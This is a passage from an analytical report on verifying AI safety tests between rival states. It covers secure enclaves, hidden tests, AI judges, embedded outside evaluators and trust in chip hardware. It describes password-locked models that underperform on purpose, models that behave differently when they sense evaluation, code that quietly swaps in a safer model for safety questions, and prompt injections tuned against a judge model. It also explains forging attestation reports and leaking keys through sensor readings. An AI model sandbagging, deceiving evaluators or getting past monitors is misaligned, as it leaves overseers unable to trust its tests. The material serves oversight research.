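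Verdicts have the same weakness if the pass mark can change. The institute could ask whether the score is below 250, then below 125 or 375, and so on. Nine verdicts would be enough to find the exact score, so the pass mark and both commitments belong in the signed settings file.

An enclave that erases everything can't count its own runs. But in the eight steps, both sides must send a decryption key for every run, whether a new key or the same one again, so either side can enforce the limit on runs by refusing to send its key.

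A limit also protects the institute from a developer that keeps trying until it passes. Trask and colleagues cite a leading AI company that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the best score. Commitments alone would not have prevented this, because the company could have committed to each version honestly. The institute needs a record of every commitment and every run, including failures.

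Limits on testing weaken the evidence because each run's score depends partly on chance. For a model with a long-run accuracy of 20%, chance typically moves the score by about 1.8 percentage points with 500 questions and by 4 points with 100. Averaging several runs would reduce the part of this error that comes from randomness in the model's answers.

The institute can recover some of the loss by having the program use the model's probabilities for each next word. According to Bucknall and colleagues, these probabilities give a more precise estimate from the same questions and reduce the need for repeated runs. Developers hesitate to release them because outsiders can use them to infer parts of a model's architecture. Inside an enclave, the program can use the probabilities and release only the score.

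### Thresholds and added noise

Releasing only a verdict protects the developer well, but the institute cannot see how close the model came to the limit. A model with 5 correct answers gets the same verdict as one with 95. If each new version scores higher than the last, the verdict will not change until one reaches 100. Reporting the score in three bands would give the institute some warning and reveal about half a bit more information.

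A verdict is also weak evidence about a model near the limit. A model with a long-run rate of 22%, above the 20% limit, still has about a 13% chance of getting fewer than 100 questions right. A developer that could try five times, with new questions each time, would have about an even chance of passing at least once. Lowering the pass mark to 80 would make a false pass much less likely, but harmless models would fail more often.

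The program can also add a random number to the score before releasing it. Differential privacy is the standard mathematical treatment of this method. It requires that switching any one answer from wrong to right change the probability of each possible output by a factor of at most e^ε, where the two sides choose ε. A smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so an observer seeing the score learns very little about any one question.

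To achieve this for a total score, the program can draw its random number from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, or 10 in this case. The noise then typically shifts the score by about 14 questions, or 2.8 percentage points. Combined with the 1.8 points from chance, the typical error is about 3.3 points. An institute with 2,000 questions would have a combined error of only 1.1 points, because the noise stays at 14 questions while the total grows.

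Noise can also lead to a false accusation. If the program adds noise before applying the limit, a model with 90 correct answers would appear to reach 100 about 18% of the time. Two states might find this hard to accept if a failed test could result in sanctions.

Repeated runs weaken the protection here as well. The average of 100 runs with fresh noise would typically be off by only 1.4 questions. The program can avoid this by calculating the noise from the two secret random numbers in the commitments, so that an identical test always gives the same result. Neither side can subtract the noise, because neither knows both numbers. A party could get fresh noise by choosing a new random number, but this would change its commitment, and the other side could count the test as another run.

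## Checking code and tests that stay hidden

When a test starts in the shared enclave, both sides have read the scoring program, but the developer hasn't seen the questions and the institute hasn't seen the code that trained the model. The institute is reluctant to reveal its questions, and the developer is just as reluctant to share its training code, which may contain its most valuable discoveries. The commitments keep the questions and code fixed, but neither side can tell from them what the other's hidden material does.

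### A test that gathers intelligence

In the Oxford report, Harack and colleagues give the example of a Verifier whose secret test checks whether an AI model recognizes a particular camouflage pattern on military hardware. If the model belongs to a rival state's armed forces, the result could reveal a weakness in that state's defenses.

Releasing only a verdict does not solve this. Suppose two rival states use the rule from the running example, under which a model fails if it answers 100 or more of 500 questions correctly. The Verifier writes 99 questions that any model can answer, 400 that no model can answer, and one that shows a camouflaged vehicle. The model will reach 100 only if it recognizes the vehicle, so the verdict, though only one bit, reveals what the Verifier wanted to know. If the model does recognize the vehicle, the Prover also fails the danger test, even though the questions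 did not measure danger.

### Training code that hides an ability

A Prover can also cheat by using training code that teaches a model to perform poorly unless the prompt contains a password. The institute's questions would not contain the password, so the model would get a low score, and the developer could unlock its full abilities after the test. Guessing the password would be impractical. Ten random letters have 26^10, or about 141 trillion, possible combinations, and trying them all at a million guesses a second would take the institute about four and a half years.

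The institute would have a better chance of detecting a password-locked model if it knew how strong the model should be. Models usually improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, so an unusually weak one stands out. Harack and colleagues therefore expect that a developer would probably need an unpublished advance in training methods to hide a model's abilities behind a password without being detected. With such an advance, the locked model could look normal for its size while the unlocked one far exceeded the institute's expectations.

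They suggest measuring the strength of the training code directly. An enclave could use the hidden code to train several small models on public data and measure how quickly they improve with size. If the trend implies that the full model should answer 90 questions but the model answers only 30, the institute has grounds for suspicion. But the developer might have written the code to detect small trial runs, and predictions far beyond the tested sizes are uncertain. The trend would also reveal how good the developer's methods are, which may be what the developer wants to hide.

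Another option is delayed disclosure, in which the developer commits to its training code now and agrees to publish it in a few years, when competitors will probably have caught up. Anyone could then check the code against the commitment and look for a password. This would catch a cheat too late to prevent the harm, but a developer that expects exposure has less reason to cheat.

Researchers have had mixed results in detecting models that underperform deliberately. In a 2025 exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained five language models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team could not reliably identify which ones did. Further training on correct answers restored the hidden abilities, but it also improved honest models, so a higher score afterward did not prove that a model had underperformed on purpose.

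The institute may not need that proof. If the rule limits what a model can do, the institute can run the extra training inside the enclave and use the score the model gets afterward. Honest models would score higher too, so the two sides would have to set the limit with that in mind. Harack and colleagues also warn that a password could hide an ability so well that attempts to draw it out would have nothing to build on.

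A model may also behave differently under test without its developer intending it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI on how models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behavior. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. Even an honest developer might therefore be unable to assure the institute that its model was not holding back.

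### A checker that needs checking

In the camouflage example, the Prover might ask to run a checking program on the 500 questions before they reach its model. If the Verifier can read the checker, it can keep rewriting its questions until they pass. If the Verifier can't read it, a hidden program has access to the Verifier's secrets, and the Verifier will want a second program to check the first. The second program raises the same problem, which Harack and colleagues call "Who watches the watchers?"

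Each step can put less information at risk than the one before. A checker that can answer only "accept" or "reject" reveals at most one bit about the questions each time it runs. That bit may still be valuable, though. A malicious checker could reject the test only if a question mentioned a weapon that the Verifier was not supposed to know about, and the Prover would learn from the rejection that it had a spy in its ranks.

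Harack and colleagues list several approaches that would make cheating harder, though they do not claim to have a robust solution. The simplest is a public checker, which could reject any question that strays from the agreed subject, such as a picture of a tank in a biology test. The Verifier could defeat it by testing drafts on its own copy of the checker and disguising the picture as, say, an image from a microscope. That takes time and skill, and a heavily disguised question may no longer reveal what the Verifier wants to know. Both sides can reuse a public checker freely, but it becomes weaker as they learn what it misses.

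The parties can also compare the hidden test with an open one. They first write a precise description of the test's purpose and structure. The enclave then replaces random parts of the hidden test with matching open parts and checks whether the results change sharply. It could also run both tests on ten public models. If the hidden test really measures danger, it should rank them in roughly the same order as the open test does. This would expose the rigged test, which would give nearly all of them a score of 99.

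This comparison would miss a single camouflage question among 499 honest ones, because one question changes the score by at most 0.2 percentage points, while chance typically shifts the score of a model near the limit by 1.8 points. But if the enclave releases only a verdict, the Verifier would learn almost nothing from that question. A more careful cheat could include a few hundred questions that public models get wrong and only a model with military training data could answer. The comparison also takes computing time, and the open test has to resemble the hidden one closely, which gives the Prover a good idea of what to prepare for.

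The Prover can also keep its checks secret until the Verifier has committed to its questions. The Verifier can then read the checks, but it can no longer rewrite the questions to pass them. A dishonest Verifier must either risk exposure or refuse a check that looks harmless. If each check independently has a 30% chance of exposing a particular dishonest test, the chance that at least one of five checks exposes it is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%.

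Each check may work only once, because the Verifier has now read all five and can avoid them next time. A Prover that had 20 good checks and used five on each test would run out after four tests. Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement could also subject committed material to any check invented later. This would worry a cheat, which could never be sure that its test was safe. Honest states might dislike it too, because they would be accepting checks that nobody had written yet.

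Finally, several states or organizations could each write a private checker, compare the results, and investigate more closely if they disagreed. The Oxford report shows how much combining independent safeguards can help. If a cheat has a 20% chance of getting past one and a 5% chance of getting past another, its chance of getting past both is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. But two checkers built on the same AI model may miss the same things, and in the worst case the chance stays at 5%. Each additional checker is also another hidden program that reads the Verifier's questions.

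All of these methods can also work in reverse, to examine the developer's training code. The developer would commit to the code, and the institute would then reveal its checks.

### When a refusal is evidence

Harack and colleagues assume that the Prover can read each check and refuse to run it. This right lets the developer stop the institute from piecing together the developer's methods through a set of checks that each test whether the code uses a certain technique. But a developer that has hidden a password in its model can also refuse the one check that would find the password, and claim to be protecting a trade secret.

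A refusal is strong evidence of cheating only if an honest party would probably have agreed. Suppose the institute initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer is cheating, and that a cheating developer would refuse a given check 80% of the time. The table shows how a refusal should change the institute's estimate.

| Type of check | Chance that an honest developer refuses | Chance of cheating after a refusal |
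|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | 1% | 90% |
| Somewhat sensitive | 20% | 31% |
| Very intrusive | 70% | 11% |

Refusing the harmless check makes the developer look almost certainly guilty, but refusing the intrusive one is barely evidence of guilt. The two sides may disagree about which kind of check it is, and the institute can't settle the matter without knowing the secret.

Refusals can also reveal secrets. If the developer accepts 19 checks and refuses the only one about a particular training technique, the institute can guess that the developer uses it. An honest developer may therefore refuse some harmless checks to hide which ones matter, but that makes every refusal weaker evidence.

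It would help if the two sides agreed in advance which subjects are off limits and that anyone who refuses a check must propose another way to establish the same fact. A neutral expert could read a disputed check and report whether it would expose a legitimate secret. The two sides could also record refusals to distinguish a single refusal, which may be reasonable, from an unreasonable run of ten.

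### An AI judge inside the enclave

A proposal called "auditor in a box" would give much of this work to an AI model. The model has open weights, so anyone can download it, and runs inside an enclave. Both sides sign a plan that specifies the model's instructions, any ordinary code around it and the form of the output. The model examines both sides' secrets and returns an answer in the agreed form. A short conventional program can limit that answer to one bit.

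In the running example, the model could make judgments that a simple filter can't. It could read the 500 questions and report whether they all measure knowledge of biological weapons. It could also read the training code and look for anything that would make the developer's model respond differently when given a password.

The designers have built a prototype that runs on real confidential computing hardware. In their example, a user uploads her chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what percentage of the conversations are about work. The judge first checks that the company's question is within the agreed scope. It then sorts the conversations, and the enclave releases only the totals. The prototype is a demonstration and is not yet secure. Anyone can sign in as both parties, and nobody with a real interest in breaking it has tested it.

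A cheating Verifier can practice on its own copy of the judge model. It could test thousands of prompt injections, which are pieces of text designed to manipulate the model that reads them, and submit the one that worked best. To make this harder, the plan can approve several models and have the enclave choose one at random. An injection that fools two of five models would then have a 60% chance of failing. That risk may deter a Verifier who fears exposure, although models trained on similar text may share the same weaknesses.

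The designers also suggest that each side put a private filter in front of the judge to look for injections. This brings back the original problem, because each filter is hidden code that reads the other side's secrets. The designers would give the filters read-only access and let them output only a small amount of information.

The judge will sometimes accuse an honest party. That party could then appeal by giving the judge more context, such as evidence that a suspicious name belongs to an ordinary product. A public log would record every failed appeal, so others could see the failed attempts of a cheat that kept adjusting its material until it passed.

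With an AI judge, the two sides therefore have to check the judge instead. This is still an improvement, because both can study the same model for months before they rely on it. But they can't read billions of weights the way they can read a short program, and the model's maker could have trained it to overlook certain things, as with an AI model that reviews code. The United States and China would each have reason to distrust a judge from the other country. They could require a judge from each country to approve everything, but then either judge could block an honest test.

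The judge also has to be capable enough for the job. It could probably recognize a picture of a tank in a biology test, but finding a hidden password might require it to understand an unpublished training method.

### Assessors who report one bit

Harack and colleagues would keep human assessors available for cases that automated checks can't settle. The assessors would work in a neutral data center, which neither party controls alone and whose hardware both have inspected and continue to monitor. They could be citizens of neutral states, and they would see only what the Prover had agreed to show them. For each judgment, they would send both sides a single bit indicating whether the material complies. The channel could be as simple as a flag visible to both sides from outside the building.

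People can notice a problem that nobody thought to write a check for. They are less useful for inspecting very large objects, such as a model's weights or training data, because they would need software to search these objects and might learn nothing beyond what the software found.

The one-bit limit applies only while the assessors are at work. They will remember what they saw, and a government could bribe or threaten them years later. Possible safeguards include banning them from working for any government or major AI company for some years. In extreme cases, they might have to live and work for years in isolated quarters that the Prover has checked. Few experts would volunteer for this, and Harack and colleagues consider it unworkable in most situations. They suggest showing assessors the most sensitive material early in their tenure, then giving them less sensitive work while the travel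 restrictions last.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have begun trying a much less restrictive arrangement. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access so that they could verify its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise.

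The company under examination would choose these evaluators, who would publish reports instead of single bits. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence and staff to be a real check, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent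 chez Anthropic* says Anthropic withheld the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, although it generally aims to share such details when the stakes justify it. The team may not share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing the removed information. The company's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs permission to publish.

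In a separate METR project, reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. They were allowed to disclose this and included a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. He also said this project had begun well before the September commitment.

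METR was still able to disagree with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's program is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it, which is close to the institute's question about concealed abilities. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four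 firms*, though it will also publish some findings.

Critics say these terms fall short of Altman's promise. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that OpenAI has not met the commitment.

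Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Two rival states could adopt a similar rule, so that either could keep a secret but its refusal would be reported.

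They would have more trouble deciding how much their assessors should publish. Cotra, who works with METR, argues that evaluators should release as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can judge whether an investigation was competent and its conclusions reasonable. Publishing the evidence may reveal the secrets that the enclave was meant to protect, but an assessor who reports only a single bit gives outsiders nothing to examine.

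The auditor in a box proposal suggests combining human evaluation with automated checks. A human evaluator with broad access to a company would work out which questions matter, then write a program to answer one of them. The program would run in an enclave and return, for example, one bit a week. The evaluator would come back periodically to confirm that the program was still connected to the company's real systems and to look for new questions. Between visits, the company would reveal very little, but the evaluator would rely on the enclave.

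## The hardware both sides have to trust

The owner of a program in an enclave, whether the developer, the institute or an outside evaluator, relies on the chip to run the program faithfully and keep its data secret. The owner's only evidence of this is a signature made with a private key inside the chip. Anyone who copies that key can produce the same evidence without the chip.

### What a stolen key can sign

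A toy signature scheme shows why. Suppose the chip's private key is 7, its public key is 3, and all calculations keep only the remainder after dividing by 33. To sign a report whose hash is 14, the chip calculates 14^7, which leaves 20. The institute checks the signature by calculating 20^3, which leaves 14, the same as the hash. A laptop that had the number 7 would also get 20, and the institute couldn't tell from the signature that the chip hadn't made it. Real keys are so long that nobody can work out the private key from the public one, but anyone who copies the private key can produce the same signatures as the chip.

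Suppose the developer has extracted the key from a machine in its own building. The institute sends a nonce. The developer writes a report on an ordinary computer with the agreed measurement, the nonce and the hash of a public key it has just created, then signs it with the stolen key. The institute finds a valid signature, the right measurement and a fresh nonce, so it encrypts its questions with the developer's public key. The developer reads them and signs whatever score it likes, without running the model.

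The defenses from earlier steps don't help against a stolen key. Registering the device in advance fails because the key belongs to the registered device. Tying the report to one connection fails because the developer can write the correct value for its own connection into the report.

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that being able to certify keys is as dangerous as having one. Someone who steals one chip's key can impersonate only that chip, and only until somebody notices and the manufacturer revokes its certificate, but someone who controls the manufacturer's certificates can certify as many fake chips as they want.

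Researchers have shown that these concerns are practical. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, a team in 2025 forged an Intel TDX report that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level even though its measurements were meaningless. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. These chips derive their signing keys from that secret and the firmware version, so an attacker who has the secret could presumably calculate the key for the newest version and pass off a chip running outdated firmware as up to date.

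### Everyone who could break the protection

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's confidential virtual machines, lists what their users still have to trust, including AMD, the cryptography, the chip's firmware and microcode, the company that houses the machine, and the program inside the enclave. Code review deals with the program, and the table shows who could undermine the hardware.

| Party | What it could do |
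|---|---|
| Chip designer | Add a hidden circuit that reads protected memory or reveals the root key |
| Foundry (the factory that makes the chip) | Alter the circuits during production |
| Firmware signer | Sign firmware that leaks data or reports false measurements |
| Certificate and attestation service | Certify a key that belongs to no chip, or keep accepting one it knows is stolen |
| Whoever has physical access | Attach equipment to the machine |

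Some organizations appear in several rows. AMD designs its chips, signs their firmware and certifies their keys. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, makes leading chips for both AMD and Nvidia, so an AMD processor and an Nvidia GPU in the same machine may both come from one foundry.

Cloud companies have a double role as well, because the company that runs the hypervisor usually also houses the machine, as the primer explains. Its customers still have to trust it not to tamper with the silicon, even though they don't have to trust it as the hypervisor's operator. A business can accept this because a cloud company that attacked its customers would risk losing all of them.

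### A manufacturer in the rival's country

AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all American companies. Suppose China sends its secret questions to an AMD machine in the United States to test an American model. The American government could pressure AMD into certifying a key for a chip that doesn't exist, then use that key as the developer did in the example above. China would receive a flawless report. AMD might well refuse, but China couldn't tell whether it had.

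If the machine were in China, the chips would be American, but the United States would worry that Chinese engineers could work on them in private for months. Chinese chips would reverse the two sides' positions. Gloria Z concludes that relying only on manufacturers from one country is probably unacceptable in a treaty, and says the biggest open question is whether the companies that create and certify the keys can be trusted.

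Better protocols don't remove the need to trust the hardware manufacturer. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) calls this trust the core issue, even as internet engineers improve how machines attest to each other. Europe has the same problem because it hopes to use confidential computing for "sovereign" clouds.

One partial remedy is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a chip's key from tiny random manufacturing differences between chips. The manufacturer doesn't have to generate the key and write it into the chip, so it has no list of keys to lose or hand over. But somebody still has to record which public keys belong to genuine chips, and both sides would want to watch. Another option is to require signatures under keys from several organizations, so that no single organization could certify a false chip.

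### What vendors exclude

A vendor's threat model states which attacks its product should withstand. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, aims to make attacks on a running enclave not worth the money. That goal is sensible for protecting a bank's customer records, but a state might spend far more to steal a rival's best AI model than a criminal could earn from it.

Intel and AMD exclude sophisticated physical attacks from their threat models, and Nvidia does not claim that confidential computing on its Hopper GPUs withstands them. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams with physical access to servers broke the guarantees of current Intel and AMD enclaves.

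The vendors mostly replied that they had never promised their products would resist such attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice about a finding that affected its recent server processors, Intel restated that these attacks were out of scope. On the same day, AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. It took the same position in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

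Both companies gave a similar answer in September 2026, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The researchers who found DDRop said no simple software patch was possible. *TEE Anchor* similarly concludes that fixing two of the 2025 attacks requires changing the memory-encryption hardware inside the processor. The owner of an affected server would therefore have to replace the processor.

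Nvidia's GPUs are also exposed, because the institute relies on the CPU's report to show that the GPU's driver is genuine. SC Media reported that attestation keys obtained from CPUs in 2025 could be used to undermine Nvidia's confidential computing.

AMD has fixed some problems that it considers out of scope. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw in its security processor that attackers need physical access to exploit. AMD still released firmware updates in December 2025 as an additional layer of defense. It also excludes side channels, which are leaks through timing, memory access patterns and other by-products of a computation, but its *SNPeek* points to two features on its newer Zen 5 processors that address such leaks.

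Vendors treat software attacks within their threat models very differently. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a flaw that let a cloud host read protected memory and forge reports without physical access to the machine. Researchers at ETH Zurich reported it to AMD in August 2025, and AMD acknowledged it and issued firmware updates for three generations of processors. An institute can guard against such flaws by rejecting reports from machines with old firmware, provided the thief doesn't have the root secret.

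The AMD primer presents the successful physical attacks as confirmation that vendors were right to treat them as out of scope. This is reasonable for ordinary customers. Gloria Z argues that all these attacks are in scope for a treaty, because the inspected party has the chips in its own building. She thinks most of the security flaws can be fixed with years of testing and more open designs. But the developer and the institute would have to choose from the chips available now.

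### Why a finished chip can't be checked

If the two sides distrust the manufacturer, they have no known way to image a whole chip themselves without destroying it. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, and leading chips are built up in dozens of layers. Inspectors could in theory photograph the top layer with a scanning microscope, strip it off, and repeat this down to the bottom. Even if this worked and gave them a detailed map, the chip would be unusable.

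They would also need a correct design to compare the map with. Nvidia guards its designs closely, and a design supplied by a suspect manufacturer might already contain the back door.

Inspectors also cannot clear a batch of chips by destroying a sample, because there is no known way to prove that two advanced chips are identical. Suppose a site receives 1,000 chips and the inspectors take apart 50 chosen at random. The sample has a more than 99% chance of including at least one altered chip if a cheat has altered 100 of the 1,000, but only a 5% chance if the cheat has altered one.

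Inspecting a sample of chips works best when cheating requires altering many of them. A state might have to modify thousands of chips to disguise the activity of a whole data center. But to steal the developer's weights, it might need only one altered chip in the machine that decrypts them.

### Simpler chips and joint production

Inspectors can examine simple chips made with older manufacturing processes, which have larger features and fewer layers, but these chips perform worse than modern ones. The performance loss is greatest for AI chips and the equipment that connects them, because these have gained the most from recent manufacturing advances. A leading model might be impractical to run on chips that an inspector could fully check.

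The two sides can avoid much of this cost by using simple chips only for security. A fast, uninspected GPU would run the model, and slower, inspected chips around it would control what goes in and out. Some designs go further and do without attested AI chips. But the features that make a simple chip easy to inspect also make it easier for an attacker to understand and modify, so it needs better physical protection.

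Alternatively, both sides could watch a chip being designed and made. This could give them a fast chip that they both trust, but it would expose some of the most valuable trade secrets in the world. TSMC and Nvidia lead their competitors partly because of these secrets, and their governments would probably regard a leak as a military risk as well as a commercial one.

Open designs solve part of the problem because anyone can look for a back door in a published design. OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square produce open designs for security chips, and Gloria Z says some commercial products, including Chromebooks, already use such designs. The foundry's work remains much harder to check, so the buyer still can't be sure the chip matches the design.

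New hardware also takes years. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that governance features on AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips, or five and a half to eight years in total. He warns that production may no longer be concentrated in a few companies by then, which would make any such scheme harder to impose.

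Arms control offers a precedent for starting early. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 depended on equipment that let American inspectors check missiles leaving a Soviet factory without learning too much about them. Work on such equipment began years before the treaty was signed.

### Sealed boxes and sensors

Tamper-resistant hardware is difficult to modify, while tamper-evident hardware is difficult to modify without leaving a trace. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for tamper evidence, as nuclear inspectors do when they seal equipment. No device will resist a state's best laboratory indefinitely, but the other side can stop sending secrets once it sees a broken seal.

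FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, combines the two ideas. A small "guarantee processor" sits beside the AI chip inside a protective enclosure and monitors all instructions and data passing between the chip and the outside world. FlexHEG's designers recommend an open design, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, for the processor's root of trust. Because the guarantee processor does the checking, the system can use an AI chip that nobody can inspect.

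Ansari identifies two weaknesses. An attacker who defeats the guarantee processor defeats the whole system, and nobody has published a measurement of how much the processor would slow the chip down. A rival design puts thousands of small security blocks on the AI chip itself, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would contain at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of an H100's total. This design has no single point of failure, but its blocks are spread across the chip with no sealed boundary around them. Neither design had a working prototype in the literature Ansari reviewed.

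The two sides could also monitor an ordinary machine continuously. Cameras, microphones, motion sensors and radar can show that somebody has opened a case without revealing what the chips are calculating. The Verifier's inspectors would spend a lot of time at the site during setup, then return for repairs, random checks and suspicious events.

Regular electronic challenges could supplement the sensors. If every important chip had to sign a fresh number every few seconds, the developer would have little time to disconnect one and tamper with it. But this doesn't help if the developer has already copied a chip's signing key, because another computer could answer instead. To guard against that, both sides would have to track the chips from the factory and watch their installation. AI chips also fail often, so a missed reply is weak evidence of tampering.

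Sensors can leak secrets. Measurements of a GPU's power use, taken 1,000 times a second, can reveal data even when the GPU is in confidential mode. Totals over longer periods are much safer. At a military site, the exact time a sensor recorded a loud noise could help a rival locate the site.

### A neutral data center

Physical attacks require access to the machine, so keeping it at a site that neither side can enter alone protects both. A large cloud provider guards its buildings against outsiders, but the two sides in a verification agreement also need protection from each other.

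This is the purpose of the neutral data center. Harack and colleagues propose that a third state or an international institution run the site, and their human assessors would also work there. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave without both parties' consent.

Each state trusts machines on its own territory more than machines on its rival's. A state can guard a site abroad, as it guards an embassy, but the host country can still take the site by force. The host also controls which people and equipment reach the site and can listen for signals coming out of it. A neutral host would have the same powers but less reason to abuse them. Using several sites in different countries would make it harder for any one host to win concessions by threatening to shut down its site.

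Both sides also have to plan for the end of the agreement. Each might reserve the right to erase or destroy every device with memory in the building without the other's permission. If the site were used only for tests, they would lose little more than the equipment, because the developer and the institute would keep their originals elsewhere. But a Prover that expected to fail could erase the machines just before the result came out. The agreement should therefore treat an erasure during a test much like an interrupted run, and count it against the side responsible.

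If states also trained and ran their models at neutral sites, tests could take place on machines next to the models, and the weights would never have to leave the building. Each state would lose some of its computing power if it quit the agreement, which would make its promise to stay more credible. But it would also lose much more if a false alarm led the other side to erase everything.

The safest site would have an air gap, meaning no connection through which data could enter or leave. Couriers could bring in encrypted weights and questions and deliver the decryption keys separately. But both sides also want to monitor the site continuously, which requires data to leave it.

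Even a limited connection can leak a valuable secret. Suppose a temperature sensor sends one reading a minute, and a saboteur can control whether the last digit of each reading is odd or even. Each reading then carries one hidden bit, so a 256-bit key would leak in a little over four hours. Keeping the sensors away from any machine that holds a key would help, as would releasing only hourly averages, but a small, well-hidden device might still link the sensors to such a machine. If the monitoring equipment is isolated as well, each side needs another way to confirm that the other hasn't tampered with it, which is an unsolved problem. A site with a few approved and closely watched connections may be a better compromise than a complete air gap.

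A neutral site makes a back door harder to use, even if the manufacturer can't be trusted, because a hidden circuit that copied the weights would still have to get them out of the building. Both sides could also watch technicians install the software, so they would rely less on a signature from a chip they couldn't inspect. The site doesn't provide these protections for machines elsewhere.

Building one would be difficult. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no civilian AI data center was believed to be secure against a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities, and that fixing this would take years. They thought construction could begin immediately, but left open whether a site could be both secure enough and open enough to monitoring. The running example would need only a few machines, so the two sides could at least start with a small site.

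### When safeguards fail together

The arithmetic for combining hidden checkers also applies to physical safeguards. If a cheat has a 20% chance of defeating the chip's own protections and a 5% chance of getting past the sensors around it, the chance of doing both is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%, but only if the two are independent. They might not be, since a bribed technician could open the case and also switch off the camera, or the sensors could contain processors from the same manufacturer as the server, with the same back door.

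To allow for such common causes, the two sides should multiply 0.05 by the chance that the chip's protections fail when the sensors do. If that chance is 50%, the result is 2.5%. The result can't be higher than 5%, because the cheat has to get past the sensors.

The two sides can reduce this overlap by using equipment from different manufacturers, staff from different countries and sensors that work in different ways. They should also check that a new safeguard doesn't reveal more than it protects, since each one is another source of information about the site.

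The same arithmetic shows the drawback of running a test on two kinds of chip. Suppose the United States and China run the same test on an American chip and a Chinese chip, and accept the result only if the two agree. If a cheat has a 20% chance of breaking one and an independent 5% chance of breaking the other, it has a 1% chance of being able to falsify both results. But both chips must receive the weights and the questions, so breaking either is enough to steal them. The chance of that is 1 − 0.8 × 0.95, or 24%, higher than for either chip alone.

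## Whether attestation can rule out hidden tools

Suppose the chips work as advertised, nobody has stolen a key, and the institute receives a valid report from the shared enclave. The institute then knows which program marked the model's answers. It also wants to know whether the developer has a hidden tool, meaning any code, model, machine or connection that affects compliance and that the institute has not seen. How much attestation can help depends on whether the tool would be inside the attested program, beside it on the same machine, or somewhere else.

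### Inside the attested program

Attestation helps most against tools hidden inside the program. The measurement fixes the code, so such a tool has to be in the code both sides approved or in data the code interprets, or else enter through a flaw that lets someone take over the program.

Approved code can still contain a trick. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper not formally peer reviewed, describes a Prover whose code swaps in a safer model whenever a question concerns safety. The institute's 500 questions would all go to the safer model, and the measurement would still match because the switch is part of the measured code. Attestation rules out a switch that the developer adds after the review, but someone has to read the code to find one that was there from the start. Nobody outside the company can do that for code the developer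 keeps secret, as Google did with part of its code in its 2026 pilot.

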